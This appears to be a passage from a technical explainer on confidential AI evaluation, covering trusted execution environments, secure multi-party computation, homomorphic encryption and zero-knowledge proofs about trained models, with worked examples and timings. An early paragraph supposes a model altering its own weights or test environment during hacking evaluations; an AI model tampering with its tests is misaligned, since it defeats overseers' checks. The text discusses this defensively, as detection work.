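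Tests of AI agents, which can browse the web or operate a computer, are harder to contain. An outside connection could leak questions or weights, so the parties would have to put simulated websites and target computers inside the TEE. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could make tests of advanced hacking skills safer. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the server would stop. But in their design the server measures software as it loads, so it would have to keep measuring to detect a later change.

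Some evaluators want to examine a model's internal activity, or change it and observe the effect. A TEE could suit this work well because an approved program inside it can read the weights and release only a conclusion. But the evaluator usually needs to know the model's architecture to write such a program. In 2024, OpenMined was working on a way to propose these tests without seeing the architecture, and the Gemini team still lists this as future work.

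Model size is another limit. The pilot's GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues want to extend the method to clusters of machines, but the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary details. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was a much easier case, and its model card was already a year old when Google announced the pilot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describes a successor two generations newer. The models safety evaluators worry about most are larger and more capable than either.

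### Evaluators' privacy

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on outside access has concentrated on developers' security and neglected evaluators' privacy. It argues that without this privacy, it is hard to trust evaluators' independence or their results. A developer who reads every question learns what the evaluator is worried about, and can correct those answers without correcting the underlying behaviour. The questions themselves can also be sensitive, since a government test about a pathogen or a software flaw may reveal what the government knows. Isaac and colleagues single out cybersecurity and government evaluations as the areas where double-blind testing matters most.

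*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that proprietary evaluations restrict access and depend on their owners' continued goodwill. When the questions are secret, the developer also cannot challenge badly written ones. Evaluators can still publish a good deal about a secret test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), asks them to explain why they developed an evaluation, which risks it examines and where its results apply. Evaluators could also let a second evaluator review the questions.

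The US government is exploring two approaches, both through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In March 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, and the findings will inform voluntary standards. The announcement does not name any models for testing.

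NIST has also announced an evaluation programme in which developers can volunteer models for testing on hidden data in an isolated government facility. This protects the questions without elaborate cryptography, but the developer has to trust the government with its model. The first three tasks concern image analysis.

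## Running a model that no party can read: computation on shared and encrypted weights

Every system described so far decrypts the weights somewhere, even if only inside a protected chip, and TEE.fail showed that the owner of the building housing such a chip can attack it. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption (HE) can run a model without decrypting its weights. The developer keeps its original copy, but the machines that answer the hospital's questions could hold only random-looking pieces of the weights (with MPC) or ciphertexts (with HE).

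The fastest systems for computing on shared or encrypted weights still take hundreds or thousands of times as long as unprotected ones. By comparison, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput for language models on protected H100 GPUs.

### Multiplying two numbers that neither server knows

Suppose the developer's model multiplies a patient's test result, *x* = 3, by a weight, *w* = 4. Additive secret sharing splits each number into random pieces that add up to it. The hospital splits 3 into 8 and −5, the developer splits 4 into 1 and 3, and each sends one piece to each of two servers. Real systems work with remainders, as Shamir's scheme does. They divide by a large number such as 2⁶⁴ and keep the remainder, so that one piece alone reveals nothing.

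The servers can add 3 and 4 without communicating. Server 1 adds its pieces, 8 and 1, to get 9, and server 2 adds −5 and 3 to get −2. These results sum to 7. Multiplication is harder, because (8 − 5) × (1 + 3) includes terms such as 8 × 3 that combine numbers held by different servers.

The cryptographer Donald Beaver published the usual solution in 1991. Before the computation, a dealer picks random numbers *a* and *b*, works out *c* = *ab*, and splits all three between the servers. Here the triple is *a* = 5, *b* = 2 and *c* = 10.

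| Number | Server 1's piece | Server 2's piece | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| *w* | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| *a* | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| *b* | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| *c* | 7 | 3 | 10 |

1. Each server subtracts its piece of *a* from its piece of *x*. Server 1 announces 6 and server 2 announces −8, so both learn that *x* − *a* = −2.
2. They do the same with *w* and *b*. Server 1 announces −5 and server 2 announces 7, so both learn that *w* − *b* = 2.
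3. The product can now be written with the triple: *xw* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*w* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*w* − *b*), which is 10 − 4 + 10 − 4 = 12.
4. Each server works out its own part. Server 1 computes 7 + (−2 × 6) + (2 × 2) + (−2 × 2) = −5. Server 2 computes 3 + (−2 × −4) + (2 × 3) = 17. Only server 1 includes the last term, which both servers know.

The pieces −5 and 17 add up to 12, but neither server has seen 3, 4 or 12. The servers can use these pieces in the next calculation or send them to the hospital, which adds them.

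Announcing −2 is safe because *a* is random and neither server knows it. If the servers used the same *a* for a second patient, the difference between the two announcements would equal the difference between the two patients' results, so they need a fresh triple for every multiplication. The dealer must also not collude with either server, because together they could add 5 to −2 and recover the patient's result.

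### Why matrix products are cheap and softmax is not

Most of the arithmetic in a Transformer, the design behind most language models, is matrix multiplication. The servers can use one large triple for a whole matrix product. For example, multiplying 128 tokens, each represented by 4,096 numbers, by a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix takes about 2.1 billion multiplications, but the servers reveal only about 17 million masked numbers, in one exchange. If the weights need not be hidden from the servers, no exchange is needed, because each server can multiply its own pieces of the input by the weights.

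The remaining steps require nonlinear functions and comparisons. Activation functions transform each number separately, normalisation divides a list by a measure of its size, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1. Addition and multiplication alone cannot compute these steps exactly, and each approximation needs several exchanges in sequence.

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses efficient approximations to run LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. It replaces the activation function GeLU with zero below −4, two different polynomials between −4 and 3, and the input itself above 3. The servers must not learn which case applies, so they make the comparisons in secret, calculate every case, and multiply each by a secret 1 or 0. For the exponential in softmax, *PUMA* divides the input by 32, adds 1 and squares the result five times, which must be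 done in sequence. An input of −1 gives about 0.362, close to the correct 0.368.

PUMA's three servers took 200 seconds to produce one token from an eight-token prompt and another 164 seconds to produce the next, though the paper's headline figure is "around 5 minutes". Each server had 128 processor threads, and the network delay was only 0.1 milliseconds. No single server could read the weights or the prompt, and in a published example the output matched the ordinary model's exactly. The third server probably made PUMA faster. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (2025) includes a comparison that lists 832 seconds for BumbleBee, a two-party system, on the same model, though the test conditions differed.

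Newer systems make comparisons faster with function secret sharing. The two servers announce a number hidden by a random mask, and each applies a key prepared in advance to get a piece of the answer. The comparison needs no further exchange. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) automated the preparation of these keys for many functions and, with one GPU per server, ran LLaMA-7B on a 64-token input in 8.9 seconds. By default it lets both servers know the weights and hides only the prompt, so this is not a direct improvement on PUMA's 200 seconds.

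Network delay between servers can take more time than the arithmetic. Ma and colleagues ran BERT-base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, in 1.15 seconds over a very fast connection. They project 3.4 seconds on a local network with a 0.5-millisecond delay, and 9.9 seconds on a slower network with a 4-millisecond delay. These projections imply about 1,100 sequential exchanges between the servers. With a delay of 40 milliseconds per exchange, which is plausible between distant cities, the servers would spend about 45 seconds waiting.

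### What dishonest or colluding servers can do

PUMA and FuseFSS protect secrets against semi-honest servers, which follow the protocol but try to learn from what they see. A malicious server may also send false numbers. If server 2 reported 18 instead of 17, the hospital would obtain 13 and could not tell that it was wrong. Protocols with malicious security attach secret check values to the pieces so a false number fails a test, but this adds computation and communication. SHARK, a 2025 system that Ma and colleagues cite, applies malicious security to function secret sharing.

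Servers can collude to read the model while still following the protocol. The two servers in the example need only add 1 and 3 to read the weight, and they could read the entire model the same way without leaving evidence in the protocol's messages. In PUMA, each server holds two of the three pieces, so any two servers can do this. Malicious security does not remove the problem, because protocols that provide it also assume a limit on how many parties collude.

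The hospital and the developer can avoid relying on strangers by running one server each. The developer's server then cannot read the scan, and the hospital's server cannot read the weights, unless the other party gives away its pieces. They would still need a dealer they both trust, or a way to prepare the random material themselves.

In oblivious transfer, a receiver obtains one of two messages without learning the other, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver chose. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Ironman* that preparing oblivious transfers took 51 to 69% of the running time in systems that combine homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation.

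Adding servers lets more institutions share control. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests neural networks with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties, although on only 11 machines. The paper also had to replace a step in the earlier protocol used for comparison, because that step leaked private information. Cryptographic protocols remove the need to trust a chip maker, but someone still has to check the protocols themselves.

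### Computing on one encrypted list

HE needs only one server. The usual scheme for neural networks, CKKS, encrypts a list of numbers into one ciphertext, which has 32,768 slots with common settings. The server can add or multiply two lists slot by slot, or rotate a list so that every number moves to another slot. Suppose the encrypted input is (2, 3) and the weights are (4, 5). Without seeing the input or the results, the server multiplies the two lists to get (8, 15), rotates that to get (15, 8), and adds these last two lists, which leaves the weighted sum, 23, in both slots.

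Encryption adds a little random noise to the numbers, which CKKS treats as a rounding error. Multiplication increases the noise, so the server rescales the ciphertext afterwards, which uses up part of a fixed budget. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used settings that allow 13 rescalings in a row. After that, the server has to bootstrap the ciphertext. It runs the decryption procedure in encrypted form, using an encrypted copy of the key, and obtains a ciphertext of the same numbers with a new budget. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps to run Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on a 128-token prompt.

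HE cannot evaluate functions such as the exponential directly, and the polynomials that replace them are accurate only over a limited interval. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 approximates the exponential well at *x* = 0.5, giving 1.625 instead of 1.649, but at *x* = −5 it gives 8.5 instead of 0.007. A wider interval needs a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more multiplications and often more bootstraps.

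This is a problem for language models, which produce a few internal values far larger than the rest. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, rotate the weights mathematically, a known remedy that spreads large values over many positions. They choose each interval from sample texts and add a safety margin. An unusual prompt could still produce a value outside the interval, and the server cannot read the value to correct it.

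The degree also depends on how much error the model can tolerate. Fan and colleagues cut the average degree for one activation function from 64 to 23. In a small test, the new polynomials raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79, about as much as the old ones did. They ran this test without encryption, and their paper has only placeholders for the encrypted model's results.

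### Whose key encrypts what

In nearly all these HE systems, the hospital holds the secret key, while the developer's server holds the weights in readable form. The hospital never sees the weights, but it wouldn't see them through an ordinary online service either. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. Used this way, HE protects the hospital's data from the developer but doesn't protect the weights against theft from the developer's own servers.

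The developer could reverse the roles by encrypting the weights with its own key and sending them to the hospital. The hospital would run the encrypted model on its own records and get an encrypted answer that only the developer could decrypt. The developer could charge for each answer or refuse to decrypt it. It would need proof that it was decrypting an answer, since a dishonest hospital could send part of the encrypted model instead. To stop the developer reading the answers, the hospital could add a random mask to each one before sending it and subtract the mask after the developer decrypts it.

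Encrypted weights would also need far more storage. The readable weights of Llama 3 8B occupy about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the form CKKS needs for calculation occupies 112 terabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues reduced this to 982 gigabytes by using repeating patterns in the lists of weights. Encryption would hide those patterns, so a developer that encrypted its weights in the same layout would probably lose the saving.

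### How fast the systems are

A language model first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of its answer, a stage called prefill, and then decodes the rest token by token. Most HE results cover only prefill. The fastest in the table comes from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a program that automatically decides how to divide encrypted calculations among several GPUs.

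| Source and method | Hidden from the servers | Task | Hardware and network | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, MPC, 2023 | Prompt and weights | LLaMA-7B, one token after an 8-token prompt | Three CPU servers, 0.1 ms delay | 200 s | Same output as the ordinary model in one example |
| Ma and colleagues, MPC | Prompt | LLaMA-7B, one pass over 64 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, very fast link | 8.9 s, plus 5.1 s to prepare keys | Within 0.6 percentage points, tested on smaller models |
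| Jayashankar and colleagues, HE | Prompt | Llama 3 8B, prefill of 128 tokens | Eight B200 GPUs in one server | 43 s | Checked on multiple-choice questions |
| You and colleagues, HE | Prompt | Llama 3 8B, prefill of 128 tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs in one server | 21.6 s | 0.035% error in the final internal values |
| Fan and colleagues, HE | Prompt | Llama 3 8B, prefill of 128 tokens | One H100 GPU | 366 s | Perplexity 12.79 instead of 12.67, without encryption |
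| Yu and colleagues, HE | Prompt | Llama 3 8B, each later token | One A100 GPU | 5.2 to 6.8 minutes, estimated from parts | Perplexity up 1.6%, simulated |

The HE systems need no network during the calculation, only before it to send the encrypted prompt and after it to return the answer. The hospital also has to supply the auxiliary keys for rotation and bootstrapping, which typically total 10 to 50 gigabytes, but it can reuse them.

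Function secret sharing requires a large volume of one-time keys. In Ma and colleagues' system, each pass of LLaMA-7B over 64 tokens used up 134 gigabytes of them. Repeating that pass for each token of a 200-token answer would take about half an hour and need 27 terabytes of keys. Storing intermediate results from earlier tokens should reduce both the time and the volume of keys.

Decoding is the main weakness of HE. At Yu and colleagues' fastest rate, a 200-token answer would take more than 17 hours. CKKS is efficient when it can fill thousands of slots, but decoding handles one token at a time and leaves many of them empty. Softmax, for example, calculates many exponentials, which suit CKKS, and then a single reciprocal, which does not. Yu and colleagues pass the reciprocal to TFHE, another HE scheme, which encrypts numbers individually and looks up the answer in a table. In one test, this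 cut softmax time from 44.1 to 22.2 seconds, while using TFHE for both parts took 57.9 seconds.

Methods that work on small models can fail on larger ones. *MOAI* (2026) reports running BERT on encrypted inputs in batches of 256, at an average of 2.36 minutes per input. When Yu and colleagues tried *MOAI*'s softmax method on two 8-billion-parameter models, the results diverged because the models' internal values covered too wide a range. PEGASUS, an older combination of CKKS and TFHE, increased the perplexity of Llama 3 8B by 30%. Before relying on a fast encrypted model, the hospital would need its accuracy tested at full size.

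*ENSI* (2025) instead modified the model to suit the encryption. It reports nearly unchanged accuracy on three language tests for a model with 700 million weights, and handles inputs of 2,048 tokens, 16 times as long as most others in the table.

### GPUs and dedicated chips

Most of the recent progress has come from ordinary GPUs. In 2025, Jayashankar and colleagues found that HE programs waste a lot of time on very short GPU functions, many lasting under 10 microseconds. Merging these functions automatically cut the number needed for one bootstrap from 1,490 to 472. Their system takes 241 seconds to process the Llama prompt on one B200, about 12,000 times as long as the 0.02 seconds the unencrypted model takes on the same GPU.

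You et al. found that eight GPUs processed the Llama prompt less than four times as fast as one, because some steps have to wait for others and the GPUs must exchange large ciphertexts. On a server with slow connections between its GPUs, their program assigned each bootstrap to a single GPU. They also cite Sylph, a hand-tuned system that completed the same task in 20 seconds.

Dedicated chips could be faster, but much of the evidence comes from simulation. Jayashankar and colleagues compared eight B200s with published designs for HE chips. The GPUs roughly matched one design, CraterLake, and took up to 4.4 times as long as the fastest, Cinnamon. Jayashankar and colleagues argue that these designs cannot run Llama 3 8B, because the model exceeds the chips' memory and the chips cannot load data from the host computer as needed. For MPC, Lin and colleagues designed an accelerator that places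 oblivious-transfer circuits close to the memory. They report that it would make complete systems 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast, but neither this gain nor Cinnamon's would close a gap of several thousand times.

### Fine-tuning without readable data or weights

The systems in the table run finished models, which requires only forward passes. Fine-tuning is harder because each training step also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights and usually takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. At the speed of You and colleagues' system, the forward passes for 1,000 records of 128 tokens would take six hours, and the complete training steps would take about 18 hours. Training often goes through the data more than once.

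This rough estimate is optimistic. If the hospital encrypts its records, the first update also makes the weights encrypted, because it combines them with encrypted information. The server then has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which is slower, and can no longer compress the weights by exploiting patterns in them. As the weights change, the model's internal values may also move outside the ranges for which engineers chose the polynomials. Nobody could detect this unless the keyholder decrypted some measure of progress.

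The parties could reduce the problem by encrypting only an adapter, the small set of extra weights introduced earlier, and leaving the original model readable. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it consists of two matrices, 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, with 65,536 weights in total, or 256 times fewer. But the backward pass still has to go through the original model's layers, so training time would fall by much less than a factor of 256.

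Running a finished adapter is easier. *Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* reports 1.61 seconds per token under homomorphic encryption for a fine-tuned model with rank-8 adapters. That is the average over a batch of 1,000 tokens, which takes about 27 minutes in total. The time grew roughly in proportion to the adapters' rank. These timings are for inference and give little indication of how long training would take.

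### Which permissions are practical

Hidden data is the most developed of the three. With eight GPUs, the hospital could get a one-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model in 20 to 45 seconds without showing the developer its prompt. One token is enough for "yes", "no" or a choice from a list. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest similar uses where a short wait does little harm, such as estimating a patient's genetic risk or finding relevant documents in a lawsuit. A 128-token prompt is only about a paragraph, so most patient records would need to be cut or summarised first, and conversation is impractical. The developer also cannot read the prompts to detect misuse, although Ma and colleagues suggest that it could still limit the number of queries and check any outputs the parties agree to reveal.

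Joint consent to every query requires hidden weights as well. If the hospital's server and a regulator's server each hold one piece of every weight, neither can run the model alone. This is stricter than splitting a decryption key among approvers, as a threshold version of the Weight Custody Manifest would, because the approved program has the whole key once the approvers release it. With MPC, the regulator can stop the next answer by switching off its server, and there is no key to erase. However, the regulator cannot see the queries, so it can count them but cannot judge them unless the parties also run a filter under MPC.

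For models the size of BERT, joint consent looks practical when the servers are near each other, with answers taking seconds to perhaps tens of seconds. For a 7-billion-parameter model with hidden weights, the only complete timing in the table is PUMA's, which is 200 seconds for the first token. A GPU system should be much faster, since Ma and colleagues' method also works with secret-shared weights, but their LLaMA timings don't show how much faster.

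Hidden adapters may be the best compromise for a company that has fine-tuned an open model and wants to protect only its additions. The servers can process the open weights without communicating with each other, and need triples only for the small adapter matrices. An adapter adds no softmax or other slow-to-compute function, so the time for a 7-billion-parameter model could stay close to Ma and colleagues' 8.9 seconds per pass. This estimate is an extrapolation, so the hospital would want to test it before relying on it.

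These methods are hard to extend to the largest models. If time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion weights would need about 45 minutes to produce its first token on the eight GPUs that You and colleagues used, and those GPUs have far too little memory to hold it. Many large models save time by using only a fraction of their weights for each token, chosen based on the token's content. A server that cannot read the token cannot make that choice, so it would have to use all the weights for every token or reveal something about the prompt.

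## Proving facts about a trained model without revealing it: zkLLMPoT and its predecessors

Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption can hide a model's weights, but they don't show the hospital how well the model works or how the developer trained it. A zero-knowledge proof (ZKP) can establish some of these facts without trusted hardware, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses ZKPs to check what a language model can do after training. Earlier systems tried to prove the training itself, which takes far more computation.

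### Inference, properties and training

All these systems begin with a commitment, usually to the model's weights. The developer can then try to prove three different statements about the committed model.

| Proof of | What it states | What the hospital could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The model gave this output for this input | The developer did not answer with a cheaper model |
| A property | The model reaches this score on these test cases | The model predicts medical text well |
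| Training | The model came from these data by this procedure | The developer left out patients who had objected |

Only a proof of training can show that the developer followed a rule about training. A model trained on forbidden records still gives genuine outputs, and training on those records may raise its score.

Proofs of inference now work for models with billions of parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an earlier system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Proving one inference took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately so that many machines can share the work.

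The first of these papers also proposes a much faster method. The developer commits to all the model's internal values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the network. The developer also has to reveal the weights on that path, so some secrecy is lost. The method's security depends on an assumption about how much internal values differ between models, rather than on cryptography.

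### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

A ZKP is useful only if checking it takes much less work than the original computation. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and in 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check matrix products.

Suppose the developer multiplies *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by *B* = [[2, 0], [1, 2]] and reports the product *C* = [[4, 4], [10, 8]], where each inner bracket is a row. The hospital picks a random list of numbers, say *r* = (1, 1), instead of repeating the multiplication.

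1. It multiplies *B* by *r* and gets (2, 3).
2. It multiplies *A* by that result and gets (1×2 + 2×3, 3×2 + 4×3) = (8, 18).
3. It multiplies *C* by *r* and gets (4 + 4, 10 + 8) = (8, 18).

The two results match, as they must if *C* is correct. A false product can also pass by chance. If the developer had reported [[5, 3], [10, 8]], the third step would still have given (8, 18), because the two errors cancel. With *r* = (1, 0), the hospital would get (4, 10) from *A* and *B* but (5, 10) from the false product. The hospital therefore has to choose *r* at random after the developer has reported *C*. If it chooses each number from a very large range, a false product has almost no chance of passing.

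For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check takes about 50 million.

### Hiding the matrices

Freivalds' test requires the hospital to read all three matrices, including the weights. The sumcheck protocol, published in the early 1990s, reduces the check to a single value from each matrix.

If we number the rows and columns 0 and 1, the entry of *A* in row *i* and column *k* is 1 + 2*i* + *k*. The entry of *B* in row *k* and column *j* is 2 − *k* − 2*j* + 3*kj*, and the entry of *C* in row *i* and column *j* is 4 + 6*i* − 2*ij*. These formulas also give values at positions outside the matrices, such as row 2 and column 3.

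1. The hospital picks *i* = 2 and *j* = 3 at random. The formula for *C* gives 4 + 12 − 12 = 4. If the product is right, adding up *A* times *B* for *k* = 0 and *k* = 1 must also give 4.
2. At these positions *A* is 5 + *k* and *B* is 8*k* − 4. The developer multiplies them and sends the result, 8*k*² + 36*k* − 20.
3. The hospital tries *k* = 0 and *k* = 1 and gets −20 and 24, which add up to 4.
4. The hospital picks another random number, *k* = 2, for which the developer's expression gives 84. It now needs only one value of *A*, which is 7, and one value of *B*, which is 12. Their product is 84, so the hospital accepts.

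A developer with a false *C* would almost always have to send a false expression in step 2 to pass step 3. A false expression agrees with the true one for at most two values of *k*, and real systems choose *k* from about 2²⁵⁵ possibilities. For matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, steps 2 to 4 become twelve short rounds.

If the matrices are secret, the hospital cannot compute the last two values itself, so the developer supplies them and proves them with a polynomial commitment. The commitment fixes a formula in advance and later lets the developer prove its value at one point. Liang and colleagues add a random number to the commitment for each row of weights, so an auditor cannot confirm a guess about the row. They also mask the expressions the developer sends during sumcheck.

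Softmax and activation functions need separate treatment here too. The developer and the auditor agree on a public table of rounded inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table, without revealing which ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that the table contains just the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the developer secretly used 2, 2 and 3. It commits to those values and to how often each table entry occurs, which is 0, 2 and 1 times. The auditor then picks a random number, say 1. Adding it to each secret value and summing the reciprocals gives 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4. Doing the same with the table entries, but multiplying each reciprocal by its count, gives the same total, 2/3 + 1/4. If a secret value were not in the table, the two sums would differ for nearly every random number.

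Large tables are slow, so these systems split exponentials into factors. For example, *e* to the power −4.7 equals *e*⁻⁴ times *e*⁻⁰·⁷, so two tables of ten rows can replace one of a hundred. The auditor has to build the tables itself, because a developer who chose them could change the function.

To cover a whole model, the proof works backwards from the final result. It reduces a claim about each layer's output to a claim about that layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. The last claim is about the test text, which the auditor already has.

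### Proving every step of training

Training repeats this kind of computation thousands or millions of times, with a backward pass and a weight update each time. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defines what a proof of training should show and presents one for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. When Liang and colleagues ran this proof system for a model with about 1,000 weights, the commitment took about an hour and the proof took ten minutes.

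Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) moved on to neural networks with Kaizen, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. After each training step, Kaizen produces a proof that also covers all the earlier steps, so the final proof is under two megabytes and takes a fraction of a second to check, however long the run was. Producing the proof is slow. For VGG-11, an image model with 10 million weights, proving each step on 16 images took about 15 minutes (882 seconds in the published version).

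Suppose a developer trains this model on 50,000 images and goes through them ten times. That takes 31,250 steps, and

31,250 × 882 seconds = 27.6 million seconds, or about 319 days.

This would be a small run by current standards. A language model with a billion weights is 100 times as large as VGG-11. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, proving 100,000 training steps would take about 280 years.

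*zkDL*, by Sun, Bai and colleagues, reports a shorter time per step than Kaizen's, less than a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights. The networks and proof systems differ, so this gap does not show how much faster *zkDL* would be on VGG-11. At one second per step for every 10 million weights, the billion-weight example would still take nearly four months.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) shows how to prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, without proving each training step. This suits logistic regression, which can have a single best solution. It is less suited to large neural networks, because they have many good solutions and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

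### Proving that training was private

A proof of training is especially valuable for differential privacy (DP), because tests of a finished model cannot confirm that the developer kept its privacy promise. An attack can show that the model leaks at least a certain amount, but a better attack might reveal more. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites a case where the guaranteed limit was 8 but the strongest attack showed a leak of only 1.6.

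These numbers are values of ε, the usual measure of privacy loss, and lower values mean stronger privacy. With an ε of 0.55, replacing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*⁰·⁵⁵, or about 1.7, apart from a small extra allowance. Training achieves this by drawing a random batch of records at each step, limiting how much any one record can change the weights, and adding random noise. *Confidential-DPproof* proves that the developer did all three at every step.

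A developer could exploit the randomness by training many times with different noise and keeping the most accurate model, which would weaken the privacy guarantee. To prevent this, the developer first commits to a secret random number, and the auditor then sends one of its own. The program combines the two numbers and uses the result to generate all the noise. If the developer's bits are 1011 and the auditor's are 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. The developer cannot predict the combined number when it commits, and the auditor never sees it.

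Shamsabadi and colleagues needed about 100 hours to train and certify a model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The model reached 91% accuracy with an ε of 0.55. But the proof covers only 225 steps of logistic regression on features extracted by a neural network. It does not cover that network's earlier training on other, public images. The auditor's computer also had to stay online throughout.

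*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves that ResNet18, a neural network with 11 million weights, was trained privately. Twenty steps took 86 minutes on a single processor core. The final proof is about 4 kilobytes, and anyone can check it in 5 milliseconds without having been online during the training. However, *VeriDP* derives its noise from the developer's commitment, with no number from an auditor, so a developer could apparently prepare many commitments and keep the one whose noise it preferred.

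### Fine-tuning a small adapter

The hospital would more likely adapt an existing model than train one from scratch. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also known as VeriLoRA, generates proofs of adapter training for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Training changes only the adapter matrices, but each proof still has to cover the forward and backward passes through the whole model.

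On one A100 GPU, proving a training step on a single example took 122 seconds for the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, and 249 seconds for the slowest, with 13 billion. The necessary commitments took another 156 and 554 seconds, and much of that work would have to be repeated at every step because the intermediate values they cover change. At these rates, one pass through 1,000 hospital records would take about three days for the smallest model and nine for the slowest. This is slow but possible for a small, important adapter.

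The proofs cover the arithmetic of each step but not the selection of records. The hospital would need a further proof that every example came from the agreed dataset. It would also receive a separate set of proofs for each step, and checking 1,000 steps would take half an hour to an hour.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that fills this gap. The developer commits to every record along with its source and licence, then proves that each batch came from the committed records and stayed within agreed quotas. For example, the developer could prove that it kept to a limit on medical records without revealing which ones it used.

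The evidence that this system works as described is weak. The paper reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step, about a seventh of the fastest time in *zkLoRA*, with a stated batch of 64 examples compared with one in *zkLoRA*. But its account of the experiments does not name the language model, and describes the proof software only as "a modern SNARK/STARK stack", which could mean many systems. Nobody can repeat the measurement without those details, so the paper is more useful as a design than as evidence of speed.

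### Commit, challenge, prove

In Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT, the developer first commits to the finished model's weights. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. The proof does not cover training.

The usual measure is loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. If a model gives the correct token a probability of one half, the loss for that token is 0.69, and if it gives one quarter, 1.39. Suppose the developer says it has adapted its model to medical text.

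1. The hospital chooses average loss as the measure and decides to accept anything below 1.1. The developer turns the model's architecture and this measure into a fixed set of equations.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The hospital chooses medical texts and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on the texts and commits to the result and the intermediate values.
5. The developer proves, layer by layer, that the committed weights produce that result.
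6. The hospital checks the proof and accepts if the loss is below 1.1.

The order matters because a developer who knew the texts in advance could train the model on them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a false result has about a 1 in 2¹²⁷ chance of passing. The hospital still has to choose texts the developer could not have predicted. If it always drew them from the same public collection, the developer could train on the whole collection before committing.

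Liang and colleagues cite published results to show how large a difference the test would have to detect. Adapting a model to biomedical text reduced its loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, so the typical probability it gave the correct token rose from about 27% to 37%. The same training made the model worse at its original material, where the loss rose from 1.19 to 1.63. A developer could truthfully advertise only the improvement, so the hospital should also test the abilities it doesn't want to lose.

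The same method works for other measures that a formula can express. An auditor could compare the model's loss for two groups of patients, or check how much probability the model assigns to a refusal after a dangerous request. The second check is narrower than the Gemini pilot's safety test, in which people read the model's answers.

The developer sees the questions, unlike in the Gemini pilot. This does not compromise the current test, because the weights are already fixed, but the hospital needs new questions to test the next version. The proof also applies only to the committed weights. To show that customers are using the same model, the developer would have to add proofs of inference that refer to the same commitment, or serve the model from a TEE.

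A valid proof hides the weights but reveals the agreed result, which can be sensitive. For example, an unusually low loss on one patient's record may mean that the model has memorised that record. A developer should therefore limit which measures an auditor can request, and how often.

### What the timings include

Liang and colleagues report these times for test texts of 512 tokens on one A100 GPU.

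| Model | Commitment to the weights | Proof for one text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s |
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s |
| Largest size, 13 billion parameters | About 27 to 31 minutes, from the reported rate | 131 s |

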